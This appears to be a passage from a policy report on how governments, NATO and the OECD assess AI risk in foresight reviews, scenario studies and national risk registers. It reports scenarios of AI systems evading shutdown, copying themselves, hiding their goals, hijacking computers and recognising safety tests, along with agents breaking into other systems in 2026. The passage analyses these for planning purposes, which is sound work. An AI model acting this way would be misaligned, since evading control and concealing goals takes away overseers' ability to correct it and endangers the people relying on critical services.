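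The World Economic Forum draws its survey panel from its own network in business, government, universities and civil society, and Policy Horizons surveyed colleagues and stakeholders. Neither group is a random sample of experts or the public, and adding respondents from the same circles would not make it one. Answers also vary within a panel. In the World Economic Forum survey, people under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards tenth over ten years, but the panel as a whole did not rank them in its top ten. The Forum's country rankings come from a separate group of over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies, who are asked only about the next two years.

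Another option is to survey specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts that covered only AI risks. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts were asked which risks are most severe, who is most vulnerable and who is most responsible for dealing with them. A survey devoted to AI can separate fraud from dangerous capabilities in weapons, and both from systems that pursue unintended goals. But a government can't use such a list to compare AI with floods or pandemics, and people who chose to work on AI risk may rate it higher than others would. Many members of a generalist panel, on the other hand, may know AI mainly from the news. It would make sense to use both, with specialists writing the entries and a broader panel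 comparing them with other risks.

### From a ranking to a plan

A high rank is a good reason to study a risk more closely, but two ranks may be only a dozen votes apart, so it is a poor reason to move money from one risk to another. Policy Horizons seems to have understood this. It gives departments a list of questions to work through, including which disruptions fall within their responsibility and who should prepare for each. It doesn't answer these questions, and the published list doesn't assign any disruption to a department.

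Rankings also tend to obscure AI risk at the point where long-term concern should turn into preparation. An official who consulted the Forum's two-year ranking to decide what to put in Britain's risk register would find AI in thirtieth place out of 33 and could reasonably look no further. The ten-year ranking, which places AI fifth, would go to a foresight team, which usually has no budget for emergencies. In 2024, the Canadian panel's average of six years would likewise have put "Artificial intelligence runs wild" just outside the register's five-year window for accidents.

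This matters more because preparation is slow. Suppose a government needs four years to pass a law, train inspectors and build a way to shut down dangerous systems. If a risk is six years away, the government has two years to decide. A planner who waits until the risk enters the five-year window will have used half that time.

The average date is also unreliable for this purpose. If half of a panel expects a disruption in two years and the other half in ten, the average is six, which nobody gave. Respondents could choose dates within the next two years or at ten years or more, but none of the 35 Canadian disruptions had an average in either range. Averages tend to fall in the middle like this when people disagree. A register team would learn more from the share of respondents who expect the disruption within five years. If that share were 40%, the team could ask those respondents to describe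 the event they expect and use their answers to start drafting a scenario that it could score.

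## Long-range reviews by NATO, the United States, Britain and the European Union

A review that looks twenty years ahead can cover a danger that a panel expects in the 2030s, which is too distant for a five-year risk register. The defence planners who read such reviews need to know what rivals will do with AI over that period and what AI systems might do that nobody intended. The reviews offer much less on the second subject.

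### Workshops, drafts and clearance

NATO's main review is Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023*, which looks ahead to 2043. The command develops the alliance's future forces and ways of fighting. It published earlier analyses in 2013, 2015 and 2017, and revived the series in 2022. The research ran from October 2022 to November 2023 and involved about 800 people in seven workshops, a conference and a seminar.

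Most of the workshops had their own task. Participants in Washington discussed possible drivers and scenarios. Those in Helsinki considered the long-term effects of Russia's war against Ukraine, and those in Riga considered how the expected changes would affect the allies' military, diplomatic, economic and information power. By the time of the Bucharest workshop, the staff had a framework of seven drivers for the allies to test. None of the listed workshops had AI as its main subject.

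The staff adapted the University of Houston's Framework Foresight method. A team defines its subject, reviews recent shocks and the present situation, scans for trends, identifies the drivers behind them, and draws implications for decisions. NATO's team collected 170 trends, partly with AI-assisted scanning tools, and reduced them to seven drivers. It dropped the STEEP categories because it thought the trends had become too interconnected for them. As a result, AI appears in the title of a driver, "Age of AI: Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Converging". This makes AI more prominent than it would be under STEEP's "technological" category, although the driver also includes quantum technology, robotics, biotechnology and new materials.

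The team built its four scenarios on two axes, the amount of disruption in the world and the willingness of states to cooperate. It discarded the world with little disruption and much cooperation as improbable, and concentrated on "pervasive competition", in which disruption is high and cooperation low. The disruption axis combines climate breakdown, scarce resources and accelerating technology, so a planner can't compare a world in which AI progress stalls with an otherwise similar one in which it speeds up.

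Only a few people write the text of a review, however many contribute. *Global Trends to 2040* (Noonan, Drozd and colleagues, 2024), the European Union's inter-institutional review, lists a final drafting team of six, including an editor. A larger core team supported them, and the ESPAS steering group gave direction. According to Caithness Business, the latest British review involved thousands of people, other governments and several international organisations, including NATO.

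Sponsors must also decide how far a review commits them. NATO's command took its description of the present from the Strategic Concept that allied leaders had agreed in 2022, so its starting point already had political approval. Britain's Ministry of Defence instead states that its review's findings are not official policy. Such a disclaimer gives authors more freedom to describe unwelcome possibilities, but it also gives departments an easy reason to ignore them.

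### Advantage and accident in NATO's analysis

The chapter on the AI driver mostly treats AI as a military advantage. The command expects countries that build AI into their weapons and defence systems to gain a "prime advantage". Its examples include drone swarms, unmanned vehicles and more damaging cyber attacks. It also worries that AI will benefit others, particularly adversaries with fewer moral scruples and terrorist groups that can buy cheap commercial technology. Some armed groups already use AI-enabled drones.

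The command also expects AI to drive change in industry, employment, public debate and the balance between governments and companies. It warns that generative AI, which produces text and images, could fill the information environment with false material.

The clearest case of AI as a hazard in itself is one of four "potential strategic shocks" listed at the end of the chapter. In this crisis, which nobody chose, fast and highly interconnected automated systems cause an escalation because humans don't oversee them. Two of the other shocks are deliberate acts, in which someone uses a new technology unexpectedly just before a confrontation or secretly uses one with effects of mass destruction. The remaining shock is serious unrest after AI-assisted false information spreads out of control.

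The command says this could happen if an automated system attributes an attack to a particular state and the response begins before leaders can intervene. Suppose a satellite fails because of a fault, and a monitoring system mistakes the failure for an attack, identifies the wrong country and puts missile batteries on alert. That country's own system detects the alert and does the same, which the first system then treats as confirmation. Each step might be reasonable given the data, but the two governments could be close to war before anyone checks the satellite.

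This is close to loss of control, but differs in that the systems do roughly what their builders designed them to do, only too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Officers could still switch them off afterwards, but they couldn't undo a war that had already begun. The chapter contains no scenario in which an AI system escapes its operators. Its warning about the "uncontrolled deployment" of new technologies appears in a passage about the lack of international cooperation and rules.

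Shorter versions of the analysis can omit even the possibility of an accidental crisis. The command's list of military implications still mentions a greater chance of "unintended escalation" from new technologies in general. But *Strategic Foresight Analysis Topics* (2023), the command's public article on the AI chapter, mentions only "intentional crises". An official who read only the article would learn that an enemy might use AI to start a crisis, but not that the alliance's own systems might help cause one.

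The command also calls climate breakdown and the loss of biodiversity "the most likely existential challenge" in the long term, and repeats this in *Navigating the Future* (2024), its summary of the findings. It says nothing comparable about AI in its main findings or in the AI chapter, where the strongest claim is that AI and related technologies will reshape states, societies and armed forces with unprecedented speed. "Most likely" implies that there are other existential challenges, but the main findings don't name any, define "existential" or explain the comparison. The lack of a similar statement about AI therefore doesn't show that NATO's analysts examined an AI catastrophe and ruled it out.

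### A later report and a missing edition

In *Charting NATO's Strategic Course* (2023), the command announced a two-year cycle, so a new edition was due in 2025. But its foresight conference in Rome that October still built on the 2023 analysis, according to the command's *Allied Foresight Conference 2025* (2025). The command held another conference in Berlin in June 2026, but it doesn't seem to have published a successor to the 2023 analysis. Some of the work may be secret, as the programme in NATO Allied Command Transformation's conference report (2026) includes a classified session in Rome on how to get from the foresight analysis to the future force.

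The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045*, released in April 2025, draws on a survey of the organisation's network of experts, two workshops, and an analysis of national strategies and other published work. Its six broad trends include the "Race for AI and Quantum Superiority", a name that suggests the main danger is losing that race.

The advice in that chapter follows from the idea of a race. It recommends that allies consider national strategies for quantum technology, invest in education, cooperate more closely on research, and weigh the energy and data that further progress would need. It doesn't recommend preparing for a failure of the most capable AI models. Its only sentence on artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, says that the effects on research will be even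 more revolutionary if anyone develops it. The chapter cites an expected date of 2029 for reliable quantum computing but gives none for artificial general intelligence.

They are more specific about misuse. In the biotechnology chapter, but not in the AI chapter, they warn that AI tools trained on biological data, together with gene editing, could let people create new pathogens that resist existing countermeasures. They add that synthetic biological weapons could in the long term become as harmful as nuclear weapons, and that an attacker probably wouldn't need a powerful state's money.

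| AI risk | NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023 | NATO Science and Technology Organization, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing frontier capabilities | Part of a driver that covers many new technologies | Part of a trend that also covers quantum technology; one sentence on artificial general intelligence |
| Loss of control | Accidental escalation by automated systems; no system that escapes its operators | Warning that over-reliance on AI could escalate fighting; no system that escapes its operators |
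| Large-scale misuse | Disinformation, cyber attacks, terrorist use, hidden use of a technology of mass destruction | New pathogens, disinformation and manipulated AI systems |

Under the four coverage questions, both documents name AI, but they treat it as a driver or a race. Neither contains a loss-of-control scenario detailed enough to plan against. For the 2025 report, experts scored each trend's impact on NATO from 0 to 10 and estimated when it would reach full maturity. However, they rated the whole race for AI and quantum technology together, so the score, like the World Economic Forum's for AI, doesn't show which danger they had in mind. Neither document assigns responsibility for an AI emergency to a particular NATO body or national ministry. A second, classified volume of the technology report contains recommendations for NATO's leaders, which may be more precise.

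### The end of Global Trends

The American series, *Global Trends*, began in 1997. A new edition appeared every four or five years and looked 15 to 20 years ahead, according to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column on the series' closure. The National Intelligence Council published the 2040 edition in March 2021, well before most governments publicly discussed loss of control over AI. A short passage on existential risks listed "runaway AI" alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It described such events as improbable, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for.

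That refers to a failure of AI itself more directly than anything in the two NATO documents' AI chapters. But the reference is brief, and none of the edition's five scenarios develops it. One scenario does describe how governments and the public respond to a worldwide food catastrophe with environmental causes, but the Council did not do the same for an AI disaster. In 2021, runaway AI had been named and given a rough indication of likelihood, but no department was responsible for it.

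The next edition never came out. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the series, after her staff had reviewed a draft. In its *Fact Sheet*, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence accuses the group of violating professional standards to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. The fact sheet gives no examples, so outsiders can't check the accusation. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* cites former officials who told the New York Times that findings on climate change had become an obstacle for the administration.

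Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI was part of the dispute, but whatever the draft contained about AI went unpublished with the rest. When one review covers many subjects, a dispute about one of them can stop publication of them all. A separate study of AI could also have met political objections, but it wouldn't have needed approval for a chapter on climate.

The closure was part of a wider move away from long-range work. Gabbard also told the intelligence agencies' research body to address near-term gaps rather than invest in long-term concepts of uncertain relevance. In September 2026 ODNI still listed the elimination of what it called politicised offices among its achievements. It doesn't appear to have created a public replacement for *Global Trends*. American agencies' annual threat assessments can't serve as one because they concentrate on current and near-term dangers.

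### Britain and the European Union

The UK Ministry of Defence has published *Global Strategic Trends* since 2003. The seventh edition (2024) looks ahead to 2055, about a decade further than NATO's reviews. It is 456 pages long and has a 48-page summary. It identifies six drivers, connects them to 22 trends, and describes five scenarios for the future world order.

Scenarios of this kind can help with AI risk if a planner imagines the same AI emergency, such as a model that spreads through other countries' computer networks, in each of the five worlds. Governments might share technical information within hours in a world of close cooperation, but suspect an attack and keep silent in a world of hostile blocs. The exercise would show which agreements Britain needs before an emergency. The planner has to add the emergency because scenarios of world order describe relations between states and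 needn't include an accident.

*The democratisation of intelligence*, by Rawsthorne, the ministry's head of strategic foresight, gives some idea of how its foresight staff see AI. He expects AI and the wider availability of information to allow better situational awareness, faster decisions and more effective operations with allies. He also mentions new risks related to fragmentation, trust and "control". In context, he seems to mean control of information and intelligence tools more than control of an AI system that acts by itself. Defence documents and AI safety reports can therefore use the same word for different problems.

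The British review doesn't make anyone officially responsible for an AI emergency, and couldn't easily do so, because it doesn't represent government policy and can't assign tasks to departments. Its drivers and trends also don't produce a score for a particular risk. The Ministry of Defence has reorganised the team responsible for the review twice since July 2024, and the team now works as Defence Futures and Force Design, according to the ministry's *Defence Futures*. Closer ties with force designers might help the findings inform decisions, although they are likely to ask first about military uses.

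One of the European Union's two series of long-range reviews is inter-institutional and appears every five years. The 2024 edition was ready shortly before the European elections. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), it analyses trends in ten policy areas up to 2040. A follow-up paper, ESPAS's *Artificial intelligence, quantum and cybersecurity by 2040*, repeats the review's conclusion that AI could be Europe's biggest technological disruptor since the Second World War.

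That is a strong claim about AI as a driver, but a civil protection agency can't use it to decide what to prepare for, because a "disruptor" could close factories, transform medicine or disable a power grid. The follow-up paper's summary opens with European leadership in the development and use of the three technologies. Leadership could help with safety, since a government has more influence over developers in its own territory. But it is a competitive goal, and the European institutions in this project are mostly civilian.

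The European Commission publishes Strategic Foresight Reports and describes foresight as part of its policymaking, strategic planning and preparedness (European Commission, 2025). CADE's *The EU’s 2025 Strategic Foresight Report* reports that the 2025 edition expressly discusses frontier AI, which the Commission considers faster-moving than any previous technology. The Commission expects new security challenges, notes that a few global actors dominate the field, and wants AI to develop safely in Europe.

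The European Commission's foresight report clearly names frontier AI capabilities as a driver. Its phrase "security challenges" is too broad to count as a scenario for either misuse or loss of control, and it has no score. Ownership is a little better than in the defence reviews, because the Commission both writes the report and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its foresight staff can at least take a new hazard to colleagues who have legal powers over developers. An emergency would still involve national governments, which run the hospitals, police forces and armies.

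### Why accidents get less attention

One likely reason for the emphasis on advantage is that defence organisations ask what rivals will do with a technology. NATO's command assumes that its competitors' present attitudes will last, then considers how they might exploit change. In such an analysis, an AI system matters mainly because of who has it. If a model fails and harms the country that built it, the analysts may not see this as a military question unless an enemy takes advantage.

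*Deconstructing the causal layers within NATO* (2026), an article about the assumptions behind NATO's foresight, argues that planners need to review their assumptions thoroughly when the strategic context changes, or their strategy will no longer fit reality. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are a good reason for such a review, because the agents did some of the things that analysts expect from hostile states even though no hostile state had sent them.

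The explanation is incomplete, though, because NATO also analyses threats that don't come from rivals. Climate breakdown comes first among its findings. The command also considers a solar eruption that cripples electrical systems, and its list of potential shocks includes natural disasters that disrupt power grids worldwide. A dangerous fault in a widely used AI model would fit in such a list. The American intelligence agencies included runaway AI in 2021, even though they spend much of their time on foreign rivals. And the EU's interest in leadership shows that civilian organisations can also see AI largely as a competition.

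The state of the evidence probably matters too. Climate scientists can give a military workshop decades of measurements, and armed forces can see storm damage at their own bases. In 2023, arguments about losing control of AI were mostly about future systems. The command closed its research on 15 November, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit brought the subject to many governments' attention. This is a fair excuse for the 2023 analysis but a weaker one for the 2025 technology report. An edition written now could discuss actual incidents.

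Defence officials can reply that dealing with these failures is the job of other bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and the European Commission can take action against developers. NATO does neither, and military planners at a workshop are poorly placed to judge whether a safety test works. Including everything would also make a review less useful, since a list of too many hazards gives readers little help in choosing among them.

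This reply is convincing about preventing AI accidents, but less so about their consequences. NATO doesn't regulate carbon emissions either, but its command still works out what climate change will do to bases, equipment and budgets. The command could likewise examine what would happen if a fault forced the allies to disconnect an AI system their logistics depended on. It already expects armed forces to rely more on commercial technology, so the fault might well originate at a company that NATO doesn't control.

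Accidental escalation is even harder to leave to others, because the systems involved belong to the armed forces. NATO spreads responsibility for foresight over several bodies, as *Strategic Foresight in NATO and Strategic Commands* describes, so someone would have to take the lead. A war game would be a practical way to begin. The command names wargamers among its intended readers, and NATO Defense College's *What foresight does NATO need?* recommends more work on "fringe futures" that challenge assumptions. The game's organisers would have to decide which automated systems were involved, how many minutes leaders had to intervene, and which officer had the authority to switch the systems off.

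## Government scenario studies devoted to AI

Unlike NATO's general scenarios, a study of AI alone can vary the pace of AI progress while holding everything else constant. It can also separately vary how capable the systems are, who has access to them, how safe they are and how widely they are used. These factors don't always change together. A very capable model that a company keeps on its own servers may help criminals less than a weaker one that anybody can download and modify.

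### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

Britain's Government Office for Science did the research for its first AI scenarios between April and September 2023 and published an early version before that year's Bletchley Park summit. The full report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025. More than 70 experts contributed.

The Office started with 27 specific uncertainties, such as whether anyone can understand a model's inner workings, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. These matter greatly to the future of AI and are very hard to predict. For each, the Office described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gives 32 (2⁵) possible worlds.

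To reduce that number, the Office used morphological analysis, which checks whether pairs of outcomes can coexist. Five axes yield 40 such pairs. If, for example, the experts decide that fully open access can't coexist with close global cooperation, all eight worlds with that pair drop out, since the other three axes can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. Thirteen worlds remained, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

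The method is quick, but wrongly ruling out one combination can remove a dangerous scenario before anyone has thought it through. The experts believed, for instance, that open access fits best with low capability, since downloadable models would catch up more easily if the leading companies slowed down. A stricter group might have ruled out open access with high capability, which would have removed the most alarming scenario in the final set, where both are at the maximum.

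| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Accidents and severe misuse |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Unemployment and public anger |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Many systems, some built for misuse |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | A system too general to test fully |
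| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Slow progress and mixed uptake |

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open source developers combine several narrow systems into powerful agents late in the decade. The agents pirate software and hijack other people's computers to finish their tasks. Attackers use them against infrastructure and public services, and by 2030 intelligence services know of terrorist groups using them to develop biological weapons. The scenario clearly involves large-scale misuse, but the loss of control is less complete because people still set the tasks, even when they don't foresee the damage.

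The Office left new British policies out of every scenario so that officials could add their own and see what changed. It also excluded any largely favourable future. Both choices suit policy testing, but they make the scenarios a poor guide to what will probably happen. The Office itself calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

### The 2023 assumptions in late 2026

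The low end of the 2023 capability axis describes AI in 2030 that only responds to requests, under human oversight, and AI has already passed that point. The Government Office for Science's June update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes agents that plan and carry out long tasks with minimal human intervention. It also replaces the "AI Disappoints" scenario with "Slow Burn", on the grounds that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively.

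Two of the turning points that the 2023 study placed in 2025 also look wrong. In one, a conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips and pushes open source developers towards systems that need less computing power. In the other, a shortage of data centres makes companies favour narrow systems over general ones. Instead, the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and general-purpose models kept improving.

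The 2023 report's scenario was more accurate about what AI agents might do than about whose agents would do it. In the scenario, the agents that hijack computers come from open source developers, while the big companies' safety measures roughly keep pace. In 2026, agents belonging to leading developers, including OpenAI, broke into other organisations' systems. The report asks whether rules aimed at the original developers would be enough if others adapt their models. That is still a good question, but the original developers' own test environments now need attention too.

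Other assumptions have held up. A few large companies still lead, and general systems are still hard to test for every use. Open models are not dominant, but they are only around three months behind, according to the 2026 update. There is no public record of an AI-assisted biological attack like those plotted in the 2023 scenario, although 2030 is still more than three years away.

The Government Office for Science reported in its first study that many experts considered existential risk from AI very unlikely. The update's key findings include serious and "potentially even existential" harm if governments don't intervene. This gives the danger more prominence, though neither statement is a probability.

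### Loss of control without rapid progress

The Government Office for Science produced the 2026 scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science department. The scenarios made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption. The table leaves out the uncertainties about job losses and global cooperation, and shows where the two kinds of danger appear.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Loss of control | Misuse |
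|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | Only minor malfunctions | False media and persuasion of voters; cyber defences mostly keep up |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Rogue systems evade shutdown | Automated cyber campaigns that last for weeks |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Systems generally act as intended | Defences stop most large-scale threats |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Systems generally act as intended | Serious incidents continue |
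| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | The leading system hides its goals and runs critical systems | Scientific abilities could help even unskilled attackers |

"Take-Off" tells the familiar story of AI that surpasses human experts and secretly resists control. "Open Frontier" is more useful to an emergency planner because it describes a danger that someone watching only for superhuman AI would miss. It has the lowest capability score of the scenarios, but operators still sometimes lose control of AI systems through misaligned goals, sabotage or failures that spread among agents. The rogue systems then gather resources and run vast numbers of copies of themselves.

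A system able to do all that is arguably not weak. A score of 1 describes slow progress by the standards of 2030, and even in "Open Frontier", AI outperforms experts at cyber security. The scenario therefore supports the narrower claim that control could fail without a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

The update also made it harder to distinguish misuse from failures of control. The 2023 version placed misuse on the use axis and controllability on the safety axis, but the 2026 version places both under security. A low security score could therefore mean that systems that follow instructions are helping many criminals, or that systems that don't follow instructions are causing damage without any criminals involved. The first problem calls for policing and limits on access, and the second for ways to detect and shut down a system. Readers have to use the narratives to tell which problem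 a low score reflects.

The scores are rough. "Slow Burn" has 3 for access in its narrative but 2 in the annex that compares it with the older set. A 5 for capability describes the state of the technology in an imagined world. It doesn't measure how likely or harmful that world is, as a score in a risk register would.

The Office also suggests testing plans against shocks. In one of its examples, AI systems pass the checks that governments and leading laboratories agreed, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate general intelligence across all applications. The finding that models recognise safety tests could easily get lost in a general scan, but an official running this exercise would have an obvious place for it.

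### Insights in Canada, priorities at the OECD

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025), the first report from an interdepartmental project, does not cover loss of control over AI. Staff reviewed the literature, followed current developments, and talked to officials and AI experts. They then wrote ten insights, which they did not rank or score, and described the present situation, possible futures and implications for each.

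Four of the insights concern private life: AI could erode privacy further, data about children could shape their later lives, smart environments could become hard to avoid, and AI could change how people relate to one another. Three are about the technology's limits. Bias may never disappear, AI may not predict human behaviour well enough to be useful, and a lack of trust could hold back adoption. According to the other three, AI could undermine the advertising that pays for much of the internet, run on ordinary phones, and give non-state groups abilities that only states used to have.

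The insight about non-state groups covers large-scale misuse in some detail, including swarms of cheap drones that overwhelm air defences and AI that helps people 3D-print parts for nuclear weapons. None of the ten insights is about a system that escapes human control, so the study doesn't supply the scenario missing from Policy Horizons' 2024 entry "Artificial intelligence runs wild". That omission doesn't mean the study failed at its purpose, which was to challenge assumptions about AI. But the study was already dated when it came out in February 2025. It described GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, as the most powerful general-purpose AI.

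The OECD's study of AI futures used a survey, which opened in August 2023 after experts had brainstormed and checked a list of 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions (OECD, *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary*, 2024). A later OECD meeting summary (2024) reports that research, discussion and the survey had produced 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and that the group selected the ten most important of each. PPC Land's *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape* gives the number of specialists as seventy and the study's horizon as 2040.

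The final report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), includes these among its ten priority risks:

- increasingly sophisticated cyber attacks
- manipulation, disinformation and fraud that harm democracy
- concentration of power
- incidents in critical systems
- worse inequality and poverty

The OECD's "Incidents in critical systems" category is too broad in the same way as the AI entries in general surveys. A power station could fail because an AI system resisted its operators or because someone installed the system badly, and the two call for different preparations. The OECD goes further than most horizon lists, though, by also setting out policy priorities, including clearer liability rules and "red lines" for AI.

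At the 2024 meeting, Hamish Hobbs of the OECD explained how the survey results would feed into scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. A department could use them as a baseline for AI capability, but it would have to vary access and safety itself. The Government Office for Science thanks Hobbs, among other outside experts, for advice or peer review on its own 2026 scenarios. Because Hobbs was involved in both sets, any similarity between them is weak evidence that either is right.

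### One hospital policy in two scenarios

Suppose a health department must decide whether to require hospitals to keep trained staff and offline records ready in case their AI systems fail. Assume, for illustration, that this requirement would cost £80 million up to 2030.

In "Augmented Growth", AI is mostly secure, but many workers depend on it and struggle when it fails. The backup prevents £20 million of losses, so the department is £60 million worse off. In "Open Frontier", attackers often disrupt critical infrastructure and rogue systems cause service outages. The backup prevents £200 million of losses in this scenario, so the department gains £120 million.

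Comparing the scenarios improves the policy even without probabilities. In "Augmented Growth", people lose skills they no longer use, so a written procedure won't help unless staff rehearse it. In "Open Frontier", an attack could hit many hospitals at once, so hospitals can't plan to borrow staff from one another.

The department can also work out how likely the bad case must be to justify the cost. If *p* is the chance of conditions like those in "Open Frontier", and conditions otherwise resemble "Augmented Growth", the policy breaks even when:

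200*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 80

This gives *p* = 1/3, so the budget holder can now ask a specialist whether the chance is above or below one in three. The scenarios can't be used to answer this, because the Government Office for Science explicitly leaves likelihoods out of them.

Giving every scenario equal weight is no substitute for estimating probabilities, because the decision would then depend on how many scenarios the paper happens to include. With equal weights for these two, the expected benefit is £110 million and the department should pay. With equal weights for all five, and the other three treated for simplicity like "Augmented Growth", the expected benefit falls to £56 million and the department should refuse. The scenarios also overlap, and the real future may combine several of them, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%.

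A cautious department could decide without probabilities by choosing the option whose worst possible mistake costs less. Paying for an unnecessary backup wastes £60 million, while refusing a necessary one costs £120 million, so the department would pay. This is reasonable for a modest sum. But if the department adds the "Take-Off" scenario, where the losses could be almost unlimited, the same rule could justify nearly any expense that might prevent them. The finance ministry also cannot use the rule to compare the backup with flood defences.

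Officials have been more willing to state likelihoods over shorter periods. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, a companion paper from 2023, says that physical security risks "will likely rise" as generative AI enters more physical systems. The health department could likewise ask specialists for the chance that an AI failure disables ten hospitals within two years. Because the question is about one event, they can give a number and later compare it with what happened.

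### Where the studies have been used

The 2023 scenarios went first to other people working on AI, as an annex to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley Park summit. The OECD's trajectories similarly contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to a note on the page for the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

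The scenarios' link to general reviews and risk registers is much weaker. The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios, and it wants the second to be a shared baseline for long-term planning. The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the risk register, and the Ministry of Defence, which publishes *Global Strategic Trends*, both took part in the 2026 workshops. But the Office doesn't identify a register entry or a passage in a general review that draws on the scenarios. It also worked with the Cabinet Office on the approach behind their joint *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The scenarios could plausibly have influenced that analysis, but joint work on its method doesn't prove that they did.

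The Office describes only one application at length, by the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials there interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts to adapt the scenarios to health and care. They assumed high AI capability and kept "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off". Their choice excluded "Open Frontier", in which hospitals would face rogue systems and frequent attacks even though AI progress had slowed. They also redefined the security axis as whether governance can manage risk without making the country less competitive, a much narrower question than whether AI stays under human control.

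## How a national risk register scores a risk

The Government Office for Science could leave likelihoods out of its AI scenarios, but a risk register has to include them. A department that wants Britain to prepare for an AI emergency must describe a particular event and score it from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. For AI, these scores depend heavily on choices the department makes before calculating them.

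Suppose the health department proposes an entry on an AI agent that spreads through hospital networks and disables patient records without being told to.

### From a proposal to a score

The department first writes a case for the new risk, citing original sources. The fullest account of the next steps is in internal guidance that the official COVID-19 inquiry later published. It predates the government's 2022 changes to the method. In this guidance, the UK government sets a low bar for likelihood. There must generally be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event will happen in the next year. For an attack, it is enough to have credible evidence that someone intends to carry it out and is capable of doing so, and that the country is vulnerable.

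A cross-government steering group then considers whether the scenario has consequences that no other entry covers, and whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences. The hospital agent could easily fail this test because the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) already had an entry for a cyber attack on the health and social care system, which would lead to much the same cancelled operations. Leaving the agent out would be reasonable if the only aim were to help hospitals cope, since staff need paper records whatever the cause, but it would mean that nobody has to work out who can shut the agent down.

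The group can also put a proposal "under review" when there isn't enough evidence to assess it. This keeps planners from relying on made-up numbers, but a risk that nobody has studied gets the same treatment as one that is probably small.

If the group accepts the proposal, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario with help from its chief scientific adviser, the intelligence agencies, industry and academics. It then records the scenario's likelihood in a spreadsheet, along with estimates of deaths, evacuations, disruption to emergency care and other harms. The Cabinet Office converts these estimates into scores.

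Experts challenge the result, but none of the ten expert groups named in the older guidance, which cover subjects from cyber security to behavioural science, is on AI. The cyber group would probably have reviewed the hospital agent. Its members would know how an intruder gets into a network, but not necessarily why an AI model might act without instructions. According to the UK government's 2026 guide, the panels now include people from industry, charities, universities and local bodies, partly to avoid groupthink. A panel for the hospital agent would need someone who studies how AI models behave.

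*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords committee on risk planning, describes the last steps. Departmental chief scientific advisers review the assessments, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and committees that include ministers sign them off.

The department that proposes a risk therefore usually has to score it, defend it and prepare for it. This gives the work to people who know the subject, but it also gives a busy department a reason not to propose anything. The Lords committee noted that the Cabinet Office had no power to formally audit departments' preparations. In its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK government kept this model and promised a stronger role for the Cabinet Office. It gave the example of a national power cut, in which the energy department works with the grid operator while other departments look after their own sectors. The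 hospital agent has no obvious owner, because the health department understands the damage but not the technology.

### Choosing the worst reasonable case

The House of Lords committee describes the reasonable worst case as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst thing that could happen and the most likely outcome. The choice of scenario affects both the likelihood and impact scores. The table gives three versions of the hospital emergency with invented numbers. It uses the 2026 likelihood bands and, for simplicity, scores impact only by the 2023 scale for deaths.

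| What the agent does | Chance over five years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Chance × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disables one hospital's records for a week | 20% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Disables most hospitals' records for a month | 2% | 600 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Spreads to other services and nobody can stop it | 0.1% | 100,000 | 1 | 5 | 100 |

The department would probably choose the month without records and discard the unstoppable agent as a highly unlikely extreme, even though the discarded version accounts for most of the expected deaths in this example.

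Dropping extremes is easier to justify for floods, because engineers can use river records to estimate how rare a given water level is. For AI, experts disagree about how likely the extremes are. Someone who puts the chance of an unstoppable agent at 3% would call that scenario the reasonable worst case. The rule can't settle the argument, because it only applies once people agree on what is highly unlikely.

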